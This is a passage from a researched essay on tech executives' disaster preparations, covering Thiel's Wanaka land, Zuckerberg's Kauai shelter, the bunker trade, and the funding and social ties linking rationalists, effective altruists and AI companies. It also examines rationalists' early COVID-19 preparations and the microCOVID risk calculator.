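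In late 2015 Thiel paid NZ$13.5 million for 193 hectares at Damper Bay, on the shore of Lake Wanaka. Foreigners needed official consent to buy land that the law classed as sensitive. According to The Spinoff, when Nippert asked about the purchase, officials told him that Thiel and his company, Second Star, had not needed consent because Thiel was a citizen.

Thiel then failed to get permission to build. Second Star proposed a lodge 330 meters long, with grass and shrubs on top, for up to 30 guests and 15 to 30 staff. It would have had 11 guest units, an owner's residence and a meditation building, according to RNZ's *US billionaire Peter Thiel ‘abandons’ Lake Wānaka lodge build* (2024). Commissioners acting for the district council refused the application because too much of the lodge would be clearly visible from a public walking track. The Environment Court rejected an appeal, partly because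 the planned trees would not screen the buildings well enough. By July 2024 the company had not taken the case further. Otago Daily Times' *Billionaire Thiel’s plans for luxury lodge rejected* notes that the refusal did not rule out a different lodge on the same land.

The proposed buildings would have sat in the hillside, and the reason on record was to hide them in a protected landscape. RTÉ called the proposal a "massive, bunker-like complex", while RNZ compared the buildings with New Zealand's existing luxury lodges. Room for thirty guests and a meditation building are not typical of a secret shelter, but they do not rule one out, since a lodge with its own staff on an isolated lakeshore would be a comfortable place to sit out a pandemic.

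The only protective feature in Thiel's New Zealand records is a panic room. In 2011 he bought a house in Queenstown that locals called the "Plasma Screen" for its large windows, and after a fire there, the repair plans turned a walk-in closet into a panic room. Rich people install panic rooms against burglars and kidnappers, and one in a closet would be of little use in a long collapse. After Nippert had asked him for comment for a year, Thiel sent a short statement that he believed in New Zealand and the future of its technology industry, without mentioning disasters.

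Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* that Thiel left the United States for Buenos Aires in the summer of 2026, while Argentina was preparing to offer citizenship to investors. The move suggests that he values having several countries to choose from, and it weakens the common view that New Zealand is his planned refuge.

Other Americans would find it harder to copy Thiel's purchase at Wanaka. Since 2018 New Zealand has barred most foreigners from buying existing homes. In 2025 the government made an exception for investor visa holders, who may buy or build one home worth at least NZ$5 million. The visa itself requires an investment of at least NZ$5 million, and its less expensive version requires only 21 days in the country over three years. The exception excludes farmland and other sensitive land, so a visa holder would still need consent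 to buy a lakeside farm like Thiel's. Williams (2026), in *Wealthy Americans are moving to this country as ‘golden visa’ demand surges*, described a surge in applications that August. People have many reasons to want to live in New Zealand, so the applications don't show how many applicants are preparing for catastrophe.

### Zuckerberg's shelter on Kauai

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does have plans for a shelter, though there is a dispute over what to call it. In December 2023 Wired published an investigation of the 1,400-acre ranch that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, were developing on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. According to Time's summary of the investigation, which drew on planning documents and interviews, the couple planned an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Its metal door would be filled with concrete, as is common in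 bunkers and bomb shelters.

Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that the space was just a "little shelter" and rejected the description "doomsday bunker", according to Smith (2024), in Fortune. Smith notes that it would be more than twice the size of the average American family home. Zuckerberg may have been comparing it with the rest of the ranch, where two mansions have a combined floor area of 57,000 square feet, more than ten times the shelter's.

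The documents don't fully support either label. Kauai imports much of its food and lies in the path of hurricanes, one of which devastated it in 1992, so a careful owner might want a strong room with stored food and a generator without expecting civilization to end. But 5,000 square feet is a lot of space for a family waiting out a storm for a night or two, and the plans show that the shelter could support people for some time without outside supplies. The only evidence of which disaster Zuckerberg had in mind is his own statement, and he had good reason to make the shelter sound ordinary.

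Stacy puts the cost of Zuckerberg's whole compound, including its mansions and treehouses, at more than $270 million, and Life.ru gives $270 million to $300 million for the estate. Lenta.ru wrote that Zuckerberg was building a $300 million bunker, which attributes the cost of the entire ranch to one underground room. The same report wrongly attributed Altman's supplies of guns, gold, batteries and medicine to Thiel.

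### The bunker trade as a source

Much of the press's information about demand for shelters comes from people who sell them. The best known is Larry Hall, who converted a decommissioned missile silo in Kansas into the Survival Condo Project. He told Osnos that he had invested about $20 million. A full apartment cost about $3 million and a half apartment $1.5 million, so selling seven full apartments would recover his investment. The silo had food and fuel for 75 people, a library, a movie theater, and video screens in place of windows. One prospective buyer wanted her screens to show the view from her home in New York. Hall said that he had sold every unit except his own.

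Osnos spent a night in the silo, so he saw the building and its furnishings himself. The sales figure comes from Hall, as does the claim that the silo could run indefinitely on wind and geothermal power, with hydroponic vegetables and farmed fish. Nobody had tested that claim with 75 people living underground. The silo held only twelve apartments, and buyers could come from anywhere in the country, so even if Hall did sell every unit, the sales are very weak evidence about Silicon Valley.

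The reports of December 2026 also rely on sellers. Говорит Москва, following Bild, wrote that shelter builders had seen demand grow in recent years amid warnings about AI and international tension. Life.ru described an American company, SAFE, as offering fortified homes to the rich, celebrities and heads of state. These statements may be true, but a firm that tells reporters demand is growing is also telling customers that others have already bought, and it can do so without naming a buyer or publishing a sales figure. The fallout shelter dealers of 1961 were just as confident, and their market was gone within two years. Estate agents have similar motives. Graham Wall told a local newspaper that a "jaded billionaire from San Francisco" would be delighted to see nothing but lakes and mountains at Damper Bay, but his remark is poor evidence of why Thiel bought the land.

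Sellers are useful sources on prices and on what a shelter contains, since a buyer can check those, but they are among the worst available sources on how many technology executives have prepared.

The more reliable sources are the executives' own statements and public records, but few of these cases have both. Altman, Huffman and García Martínez explained what they feared and what they had bought, but their statements are the only evidence of the purchases. The public records on Thiel and Zuckerberg include citizenship files, council decisions and building plans, but neither man has said that he was preparing for a collapse, and Zuckerberg has denied it. The strongest evidence of motive therefore concerns mostly modest preparations, such as food, motorcycles and a few acres. The estates that dominate the headlines are the best documented, but their purpose is the least certain.

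## The social ties between founders, rationalists, effective altruists and AI companies

Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, whose retreats drew so much attention, were also involved in the early history of AI safety. Thiel was one of the field's first large donors, and Altman co-founded OpenAI, which later received $30 million from funders worried about existential risk. Such ties are well documented, but they mostly concern who paid, employed or lived with whom. It is harder to determine whether founders caught their fear of catastrophe from rationalists and effective altruists, or whether anyone stored food or bought land because of these ties.

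### The first donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is known for warning against superhuman AI, but it originally aimed to build it. Its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

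The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, Thiel began a drive to match donations up to $100,000. The institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong during those years. The institute, its donors and the rationalist community therefore developed together in the same region as the technology companies.

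Thiel's money mattered because it came early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 and lists it as a past donor, meaning one that has given less than $500 in the last five years. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype, has given nearly the same amount. He also co-founded two organizations that study existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

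The list leaves out anonymous donors. By far the largest donor it names is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), traces Open Philanthropy to a partnership formed in 2011 between Good Ventures and GiveWell. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had set up Good Ventures, a foundation, to give away most of their fortune. Holden Karnofsky had founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, after leaving a hedge fund. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records that in October 2017 it recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which was more than twice the total Thiel had given.

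### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Thiel promised it money, as did Reid Hoffman, who later guessed how many billionaires had apocalypse insurance. Effective altruists began supporting it a little later. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board to help oversee safety. The funders were paying for influence over an organization that was building the technology they feared, and Good Ventures acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI.

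When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic announced that Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and that Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to effective altruism, led the second round.

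| Donor | Gifts to MIRI, as of April 2026 | Part in the early funding of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel, through his foundation | $1.63 million | Promised money to OpenAI in 2015 |
| Tallinn | $1.63 million | Led Anthropic's first round in 2021 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, mainly through Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | Grant to OpenAI in 2017; Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first round |
| Bankman-Fried, through his trading firm Alameda Research | $0.13 million | Led Anthropic's second round in 2022 |

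Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and Nolan reports that many also came from effective altruism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least a tenth of their income, and that Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th. When the post appeared, the trust that oversees Anthropic included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, had joined the company in January 2025.

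The post complained about statements by Daniela Amodei and Askell. Amodei had told Wired that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell had said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". An Anthropic employee replied that the quotations were misleading on their own. This employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than an effective altruist organization.

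Part of the awkwardness about effective altruism dates from November 2022, when FTX collapsed. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. Hao writes that after the collapse, many people in the technology industry quickly stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept the same friends, values and vocabulary. Counting effective altruists at an AI company by whom they know and where they donate will therefore give a higher number than counting those who use the label.

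Anthropic's founders still talk about giving in the terms of effective altruism. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) retells how Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei became friends as doctoral students, during a car ride on which they discussed what kinds of charity could do the most good. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price set for Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. The founders would keep an average of $4 billion each, enough to pay for preparations for a catastrophe, so the pledge is little evidence of whether any of them would prepare for one.

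### Where people meet

Much of the network's conversation takes place publicly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people argue about forecasts, publish research and explain their career choices. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith set out at length the reasons for changing jobs in November 2025 and what safety-minded people should think about working for AI companies. Hao reports that forum users encouraged one another to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to influence the companies from inside. The forums also spread vocabulary that the wider industry picked up, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

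The face-to-face network centers on the Bay Area, especially Berkeley. An office building at 2150 Shattuck Avenue houses several AI safety groups, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy models. The team behind LessWrong runs a conference venue, Lighthaven, nearby. Shared houses like Karnofsky's have been common, and people from elsewhere join at conferences, such as the 2015 meeting on AI safety that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute organized in Puerto Rico.

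Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley "largely worked only with other EA people" and mostly lived, partied and dated among themselves. Hao is a severe critic of the movement and gives no figures, but the overlapping jobs, houses and marriages around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic fit the description. The description fits less well outside this core. MIRI alone has had 4,813 donors, and someone in Ohio can read the movement's arguments on LessWrong without sharing a house with other members.

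The separateness also has intellectual drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI avoided some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. Academic peer review, despite its faults, sends a paper to people outside the author's social circle.

### Whether it is one community

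*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct academic study of the network. Ahmed and colleagues examined how its members build and maintain it through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge.

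In their account, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job at a technology company. There the student reads safety papers posted to the same forums and may start contributing. Prizes and grants pay for work on questions the community already considers important, and that work gives newcomers a reason to agree. Members take these ideas with them into companies, universities and government.

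This convincingly describes how the ideas spread, but it is weaker evidence that a single community exists, because forums and prize competitions attract the most enthusiastic members. A university researcher who works on making AI reliable and never reads LessWrong would hardly appear in such a study.

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the idea that AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that people in the field often talk as if it were narrower, in particular as if its goal were to prevent catastrophes from future systems. This supports the view that fear of catastrophe unites much of the field. But people who share that fear don't necessarily agree on what to do about it, and by the end of 2026 they were disagreeing very publicly.

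### The break with Anthropic in 2026

For most of its first five years, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers among its closest allies. In September 2026, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned after three years, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

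On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development and lobbying to weaken safety bills. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters that day.

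The signatories included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the chair and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which published its own condemnation (2026) on the same day. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, given MIRI more than $1.6 million and led Anthropic's first funding round. Five years after that round, leaders of the two nonprofits were telling the public to reject Anthropic.

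However, a signature does not prove membership in the AI safety community. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking effective altruism. Not everyone in the community turned against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a prominent rationalist writer and past donor to MIRI, praised the company's bold stands and relatively strong safety culture, but called that culture inadequate and some of its conduct deeply disappointing. He thought Anthropic could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough.

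Anthropic argues that a careful company at the front of the field can make rivals compete on safety. At its stock market debut, Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The two sides agree that AI might destroy humanity but disagree about whether people who believe this should be building it. Anthropic's own prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". Because this shared fear leads some people to join an AI company and others to protest outside it, it is unlikely to lead all of them to the same decision about storing food.

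### Whether the network leads people to prepare

People who connect these groups with prepping may mean that members share beliefs about catastrophe, that they give each other practical advice, or that joining a group makes people prepare. Each claim needs different evidence, and people easily mistake proof of one for proof of the others.

The evidence for shared beliefs is strong, and includes the grants, the forums, the two academic studies and what members write under their own names. Some founders with retreats hold similar beliefs. In 2016 Altman feared a synthetic virus, an attack by AI and nuclear war, and Hao lists pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI as the existential risks that effective altruists consider most pressing. The similarity suggests a connection, but someone could arrive at the same list just by reading the news. Most of the executives whom Osnos interviewed worried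 instead about events unlikely to end humanity, such as earthquakes, civil unrest and anger among unemployed drivers.

There is also good evidence that people shared practical advice, at least at certain moments. Rationalists told each other what to buy in the first weeks of COVID-19, and some Anthropic employees later looked for land. But the executives Osnos described got their advice from private Facebook groups, a friend at a hedge fund, or an acquaintance who knew a broker of missile silos. The founders and the rationalists may have had friends in common but gotten their advice from different places.

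It is much harder to show that membership causes people to prepare, because worried people are more likely to join. Suppose that half of all worriers and a tenth of other people store supplies, whether or not they are members. If 80 of every 100 members are worriers, 42 of them will have supplies (40 worriers and 2 others). If only 20 of every 100 colleagues outside the network are worriers, 18 will have supplies (10 worriers and 8 others). In this invented example, members are more than twice as likely to prepare even though membership has no effect. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same people about their supplies before and after they joined, or compare members with colleagues who were equally worried to begin with.

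The comparison is also distorted because rationalists post their reasoning online, often with probabilities, while most preppers avoid describing their supplies to strangers. A search will therefore find more preparation among rationalists even if they prepare no more than other people with similar jobs and incomes.

Thiel's first fundraising drive for the Singularity Institute ended in February 2006, and he obtained his New Zealand investor visa the same year. The timing does not show that hearing about the dangers of AI led him to arrange an escape, and he had first visited the country in 1995.

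People clearly don't need to belong to the effective altruism movement to prepare for catastrophe. Steve Huffman, Antonio García Martínez and Mark Zuckerberg have no known tie to it, although Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz. The movement took shape around 2010, so it could not have influenced the programmers who moved to the country before 2000 or Mel Tappan's readers in the 1970s.

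Effective altruism also gives its members a reason not to prepare. Most of its work aims to prevent harm, whether by distributing bed nets against malaria, ending factory farming or making AI safer. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research connected to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022. The movement also asks people to compare every expense with the good the money could do elsewhere. GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. The $20,000 a year for a family retreat in the earlier invented example could save several strangers every year, whether or not the catastrophe ever came. A committed effective altruist might still store a month's food, but would find the retreat hard to justify.

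## Rationalists and technology workers in the first weeks of COVID-19

In early 2020, some rationalists and technology workers stocked food, bought masks and stopped shaking hands weeks before American officials told them to. They thought a new coronavirus, which scientists had identified in China in January, might become a pandemic. Unlike the catastrophes that most people in this history prepared for, the COVID-19 pandemic happened. The people who prepared for it left dated posts that can be compared with the official advice of the same week.

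### January to March 2020

On January 30, Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked on Twitter whether the new coronavirus was the pandemic that public health experts had warned about for years. If so, he expected closed borders, remote work and face masks. The next day the news site Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." Vox later deleted the tweet, according to The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19*.

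Andreessen Horowitz put a sign on its door asking visitors not to shake hands. Business Insider reported it after the technology researcher Tim Hwang posted a photo on February 6. A week later Recode, Vox's technology site, described the industry as anxious, although city officials said the virus was contained for now, in a summary reprinted by Stanford Global Health (2020). In *Can handshakes spread coronavirus*, Smothers made fun of business leaders "with no medical expertise to speak of" for acting on their own. She wrote that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not advise avoiding contact with people who seemed healthy, and that hand washing would make handshake bans unnecessary. By March 5 several American cities had declared emergencies, and The Japan Times' *Tech firms can track COVID-19 searches* (2020) suggested that the firm people had mocked might have been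 worth listening to.

The danger was real, but the sign's precaution mostly addressed the wrong route of transmission. The virus spread mainly through the air, so a visitor who avoided touching anyone but then sat in a meeting room for an hour was hardly any safer. Smothers's advice to wash had the same weakness.

The best-known rationalist warning, Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), appeared on the blog Putanumonit on February 27. It told readers to buy food, soap and medicine and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home. Falkovich had sold a tenth of his stocks and started buying respirators and beans soon after February 17. On February 28, LessWrong opened its *Coronavirus Justified Practical Advice Thread*, which required an explanation for every tip.

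Effective altruists in the Bay Area canceled their larger meetings the following week. In *All Bay Area EA events will be postponed until further notice*, one organizer estimated that it would make sense to cancel once several thousand people in the region were infected. The organizer thought infections might be four doublings short of that number or might have passed it a week earlier, and that canceling two weeks too soon would do little harm. The organizer was puzzled that the CDC and school districts had not moved faster, and saw this as a reason for doubt. Within two days, two counties had recommended canceling nonessential public events, though San Francisco still advised organizers not to. Facebook told its Bay Area staff on March 5 to work from home (Abril 2020, *Facebook advises Bay Area employees to stay home amid coronavirus concerns*).

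Official statements varied more than later accounts of complacency suggest. Perkins Coie's *Coronavirus Coverage* (2020), a law firm's note to technology clients, quoted the CDC in early February as calling the potential threat "high". San Francisco declared an emergency on February 25 but said residents "remain at low risk", according to the city's *Mayor London Breed declares local emergency to prepare for coronavirus* (2020). The city banned events of 100 or more people on March 13, as listed in Funcheap's *List of SF Event Cancellations Due to Coronavirus*, and ordered residents to stay at home three days later.

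| 2020 | Rationalists and technology workers | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| January 30–31 | Srinivasan asks whether this is the long-expected pandemic | World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
| February 6 | Photo of the handshake sign appears | CDC calls the potential threat high |
| Mid-February | Falkovich starts buying supplies | Bay Area officials say the virus is contained for now |
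| February 25–28 | *Seeing the Smoke*; LessWrong's advice thread | San Francisco declares an emergency but calls the risk to residents low |
| March 4–6 | Effective altruists cancel events; Facebook sends staff home | Two counties advise canceling events; San Francisco does not |
| March 13–16 | | San Francisco bans large events, then orders residents to stay at home |

The first people to stock up did so about a month before the stay-at-home order, while the organizers who canceled events did so only days before their county governments acted.

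### Why they bought food in February

An infection that keeps doubling looks harmless for a long time. Falkovich illustrated this with a well-known puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people guess day 24.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist writer, applied the same arithmetic to the Bay Area on March 2, in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020). The region had 10 reported cases. In his middle scenario, it actually had 100, and the number doubled every three and a half days. After a week there would be 400 cases, 300 of them new. In a population of 8 million, each person had roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance of catching the virus that week, so Alexander saw no need to shut himself in yet. But four weeks of the same growth, or eight doublings, would turn 100 cases into 25,600,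 about one resident in 310. Someone who waited until the danger was obvious would be shopping when everyone else was, and when many more people were infected.

A reader of *Seeing the Smoke* objected that Ebola had also grown exponentially for a while and then leveled off. No outbreak doubles forever, and the arithmetic of doubling doesn't predict which ones will level off as Ebola did. It does show that waiting to find out uses up most of the time in which preparing is easy.

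The preparation was also cheap. Falkovich estimated that a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, the purchase was worthwhile if the supplies would prevent more than $1,000 of harm when one occurred. Alexander thought readers probably did not need to store water or have a generator, since Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, still had running water and electricity. Stored food mattered because it kept people out of crowded shops.

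But Falkovich wrote mainly about embarrassment. He described a 1960s experiment in which people sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. People who were alone soon left, but nearly everyone stayed if two others seemed unconcerned. He thought Americans were watching one another in the same way, and told his readers they now had his permission to prepare.

He credited rationality with teaching people to react to smoke. One reader doubted this, because the mathematics was no harder than schoolwork, and suggested that the community had instead helped by giving people company in their dissent. In conformity experiments, people resist a group more easily when one other person disagrees with it. Another reader, in Australia, wrote that the post was what first made them take the virus seriously, stock food and pull their child out of school. A single comment is thin evidence, but in this one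 a person says directly that they prepared because of what a rationalist wrote. Shared beliefs and friendships alone would not be evidence of that.

### Alexander's case against waiting for proof

By April, many people were blaming journalists and experts for failing to predict the pandemic. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) argued that this criticism was too lenient. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought prediction had been hard for everyone. The stock market had reached a record high on February 12. On February 20, the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked out for their accuracy, gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, but there were.

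Alexander attributed the failure to how people treated small probabilities. He had once surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning about cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for cryonics, put the chance of success at 12 percent, and a control group with no interest in it said 15 percent. The control group seems to have taken 15 percent to mean "no", while the users thought a 12 percent chance of a much longer life was a bargain.

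Alexander thought the press had treated the coronavirus the way the control group treated cryonics, by waiting for proof. He argued that a journalist who believed there was a 10 percent chance of disaster should have put that in the headline. He praised Kelsey Piper of Vox, who wrote on February 6 that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that it still might be, and advised readers to buy supplies. Her advice was right even though her forecast was wrong. A writer at UnHerd accepted Alexander's argument and summarized it as likelihood multiplied by impact, which is the same as the insurance argument.

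The argument works well for stocking up on food. Even at the superforecasters' 3 percent, $100 of food is worth buying if it would avert a little over $3,300 of harm. Alexander also wanted governments to impose quarantines and social distancing at a 10 or 20 percent risk. Whether that is justified depends on how often a government would close schools and businesses for an outbreak that then faded, and he didn't estimate the harm those closures would do. He suggested that the people who worried early had reacted better than the experts to the same probability. But he had no record of what probabilities they had held in February, and some of them may simply have been more pessimistic.

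### The microCOVID calculator

Friends in biosecurity warned the residents of Ibasho, a shared house in San Francisco, about COVID-19 as early as January and February 2020. The residents locked down in March and then spent four months negotiating over dentists, haircuts and first dates. By summer, people wanted to know whether they could see their friends, and six of the residents built a calculator to answer that. One of the six, Catherine Olsson, was an AI safety researcher who thought a lot about existential risk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science*.

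Rules like theirs spread through the network. Kaleidoscope, another shared house in the city, adapted its rules from those of a house called Dreamship and borrowed more from Ibasho. Dreamship had built on the protocol of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

Olsson's group modeled its unit on the micromort. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, with or without symptoms. The microCOVID Project's *White Paper* calculates the cost of meeting one person as

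*chance that the activity transmits the virus if the other person is infected × the other person's chance of being infected, in millionths.*

The project's example is having coffee indoors with a friend in a region where 1 person in 1,000 is infected. The friend's chance of being infected is therefore 1,000 in a million. The project estimates the risk from the coffee at about 60 microCOVIDs, which implies a 6 percent chance of transmission if the friend is infected. The household aimed to keep each person's risk below 1 percent a year, or 10,000 microCOVIDs. Living with eight other people accounted for most of that, which left each resident 2,400 a year, enough for 40 such coffees if they took no other risks.

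Prevalence and precautions then multiply or divide the estimated risk. The project estimates that a well-fitted N95 mask cuts the wearer's risk to one-eighth and that six feet of distance halves it, though its makers were unsure exactly how precautions combine. The last three rows below apply those figures to the published example.

| Meeting | Calculation | microCOVIDs | Meetings a year on a budget of 2,400 |
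|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 1 in 1,000 infected | 6% × 1,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Coffee, 1 in 100 infected | 6% × 10,000 | 600 | 4 |
| Visit in an N95, 1 in 100 infected | 600 ÷ 8 | 75 | 32 |
| The same visit, six feet apart | 75 ÷ 2 | 37.5 | 64 |

Readers cannot use the calculator to work out how large their budget should be. In its answers to readers, the microCOVID Project justified a 1 percent budget by comparing it with driving. A 1 percent chance of infection meant up to a 0.12 percent chance of symptoms lasting at least four months, while a year of average American driving carried a 0.11 percent chance of an injury with lasting effects. However, the driving figure counts injuries that still impaired people five years later, which is much worse than four months of symptoms. The budget was therefore stricter than the comparison suggests for someone thinking only of their own health. The project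 had another reason to be strict, because an infected person would probably pass the virus on.

The project also published its mistakes. It had once advised users to treat people who worked outside the home as two or three times as risky as average. It withdrew that advice after concluding that the underlying studies were out of date and that such workers differed too much from one another. For some people in the house, calculating the risk was a reason to go out more. Benjamin Shaya, a Google engineer who worked on the calculator, told IEEE Spectrum that they had wanted to avoid COVID no matter what, which he thought was out of proportion.

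### How good the foresight was

People who worried early about the virus did better on masks than officials did. On March 2, while the CDC was recommending against masks, Alexander described wearing a respirator on a packed subway train. He had bought it for the previous year's wildfire smoke. The same post wrongly stated that the coronavirus "isn't airborne", though Alexander had warned at the top that some of what followed would almost certainly be wrong.

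LessWrong's thread made a similar mistake. Two weeks after it opened, the *Coronavirus Justified Practical Advice Summary* put copper tape at the top of its list, because copper kills viruses on door handles and other surfaces. The tape cost $11 and took half an hour's work, and several people cut themselves on it. The second tip was to leave packages untouched for 48 hours. The thread required contributors to justify their advice, and they backed both tips with laboratory studies, but surfaces turned out to play little part in spreading the virus.

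Some members thought they had been late. Alexander, who started preparing "half-heartedly" in mid-February and advised readers to do so only in March, gave himself a B-minus. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2020) apologized to a friend who had emailed him on February 4. He had failed to warn the friend properly because he was afraid of ridicule. Both of the friend's parents later caught the virus. Aaronson also argued that experts had known so little that people had no reason to trust them over common sense. Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) disputed this but admitted that the experts' models relied on noisy data and dubious assumptions.

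Falkovich (2020) also posted *Seeing the Smoke* on LessWrong. The most careful check of its timing came from a member who later reviewed it there and went through the *New York Times* for February week by week. The *Times* ran 85 articles on the virus in the first week, including one on February 2 saying that it looked increasingly like a pandemic. By the time Falkovich's post appeared, the paper was publishing advice on how to protect a family. The reviewer concluded that the post was roughly in step with the *Times* and was mainly valuable as a message from one member of the rationalist community to the others.

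The reviewer was more impressed by the stock sale, since the market fell 32 percent from its February peak. But Falkovich had sold only a tenth of his stocks, so even buying back at the bottom would have saved him only about 3 percent of his holdings.

The Bulwark likewise found that the claim that the press had missed the threat relied on cherry-picked headlines. Three days after the notorious Vox tweet, the same account wrote that the virus was on track to become a pandemic, and the *Washington Post* had been printing warnings since January. Someone could select headlines like these to make an equally impressive case for the opposite view. The article was mainly a response to conservative critics of the press, but its evidence applies just as well to rationalist complaints. That evidence does not clear journalists altogether. Piper, whom Alexander had held up as a model, said afterward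 that she had not pushed harder because she did not want to sound alarmist.

### The alarms nobody remembers

In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola in much the same terms she used for the coronavirus six years later. She quoted a CDC projection of a million cases within months, but there were about 30,000. Alexander later defended her article, arguing that her warnings might have helped contain the disease and that, in any case, she had said only that the outbreak could become terrible and that people should prepare.

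This is a fair defense of Tufekci's advice, but if we don't count a warning as a failed prediction when no disaster follows, we can't count it as a successful one when a disaster does. Suppose 1,000 bloggers each raise the alarm about one outbreak in ten, chosen at random. When a pandemic comes, about 100 of them will have warned of it by luck. People will quote those 100 for years, and few will check what they wrote about the other outbreaks.

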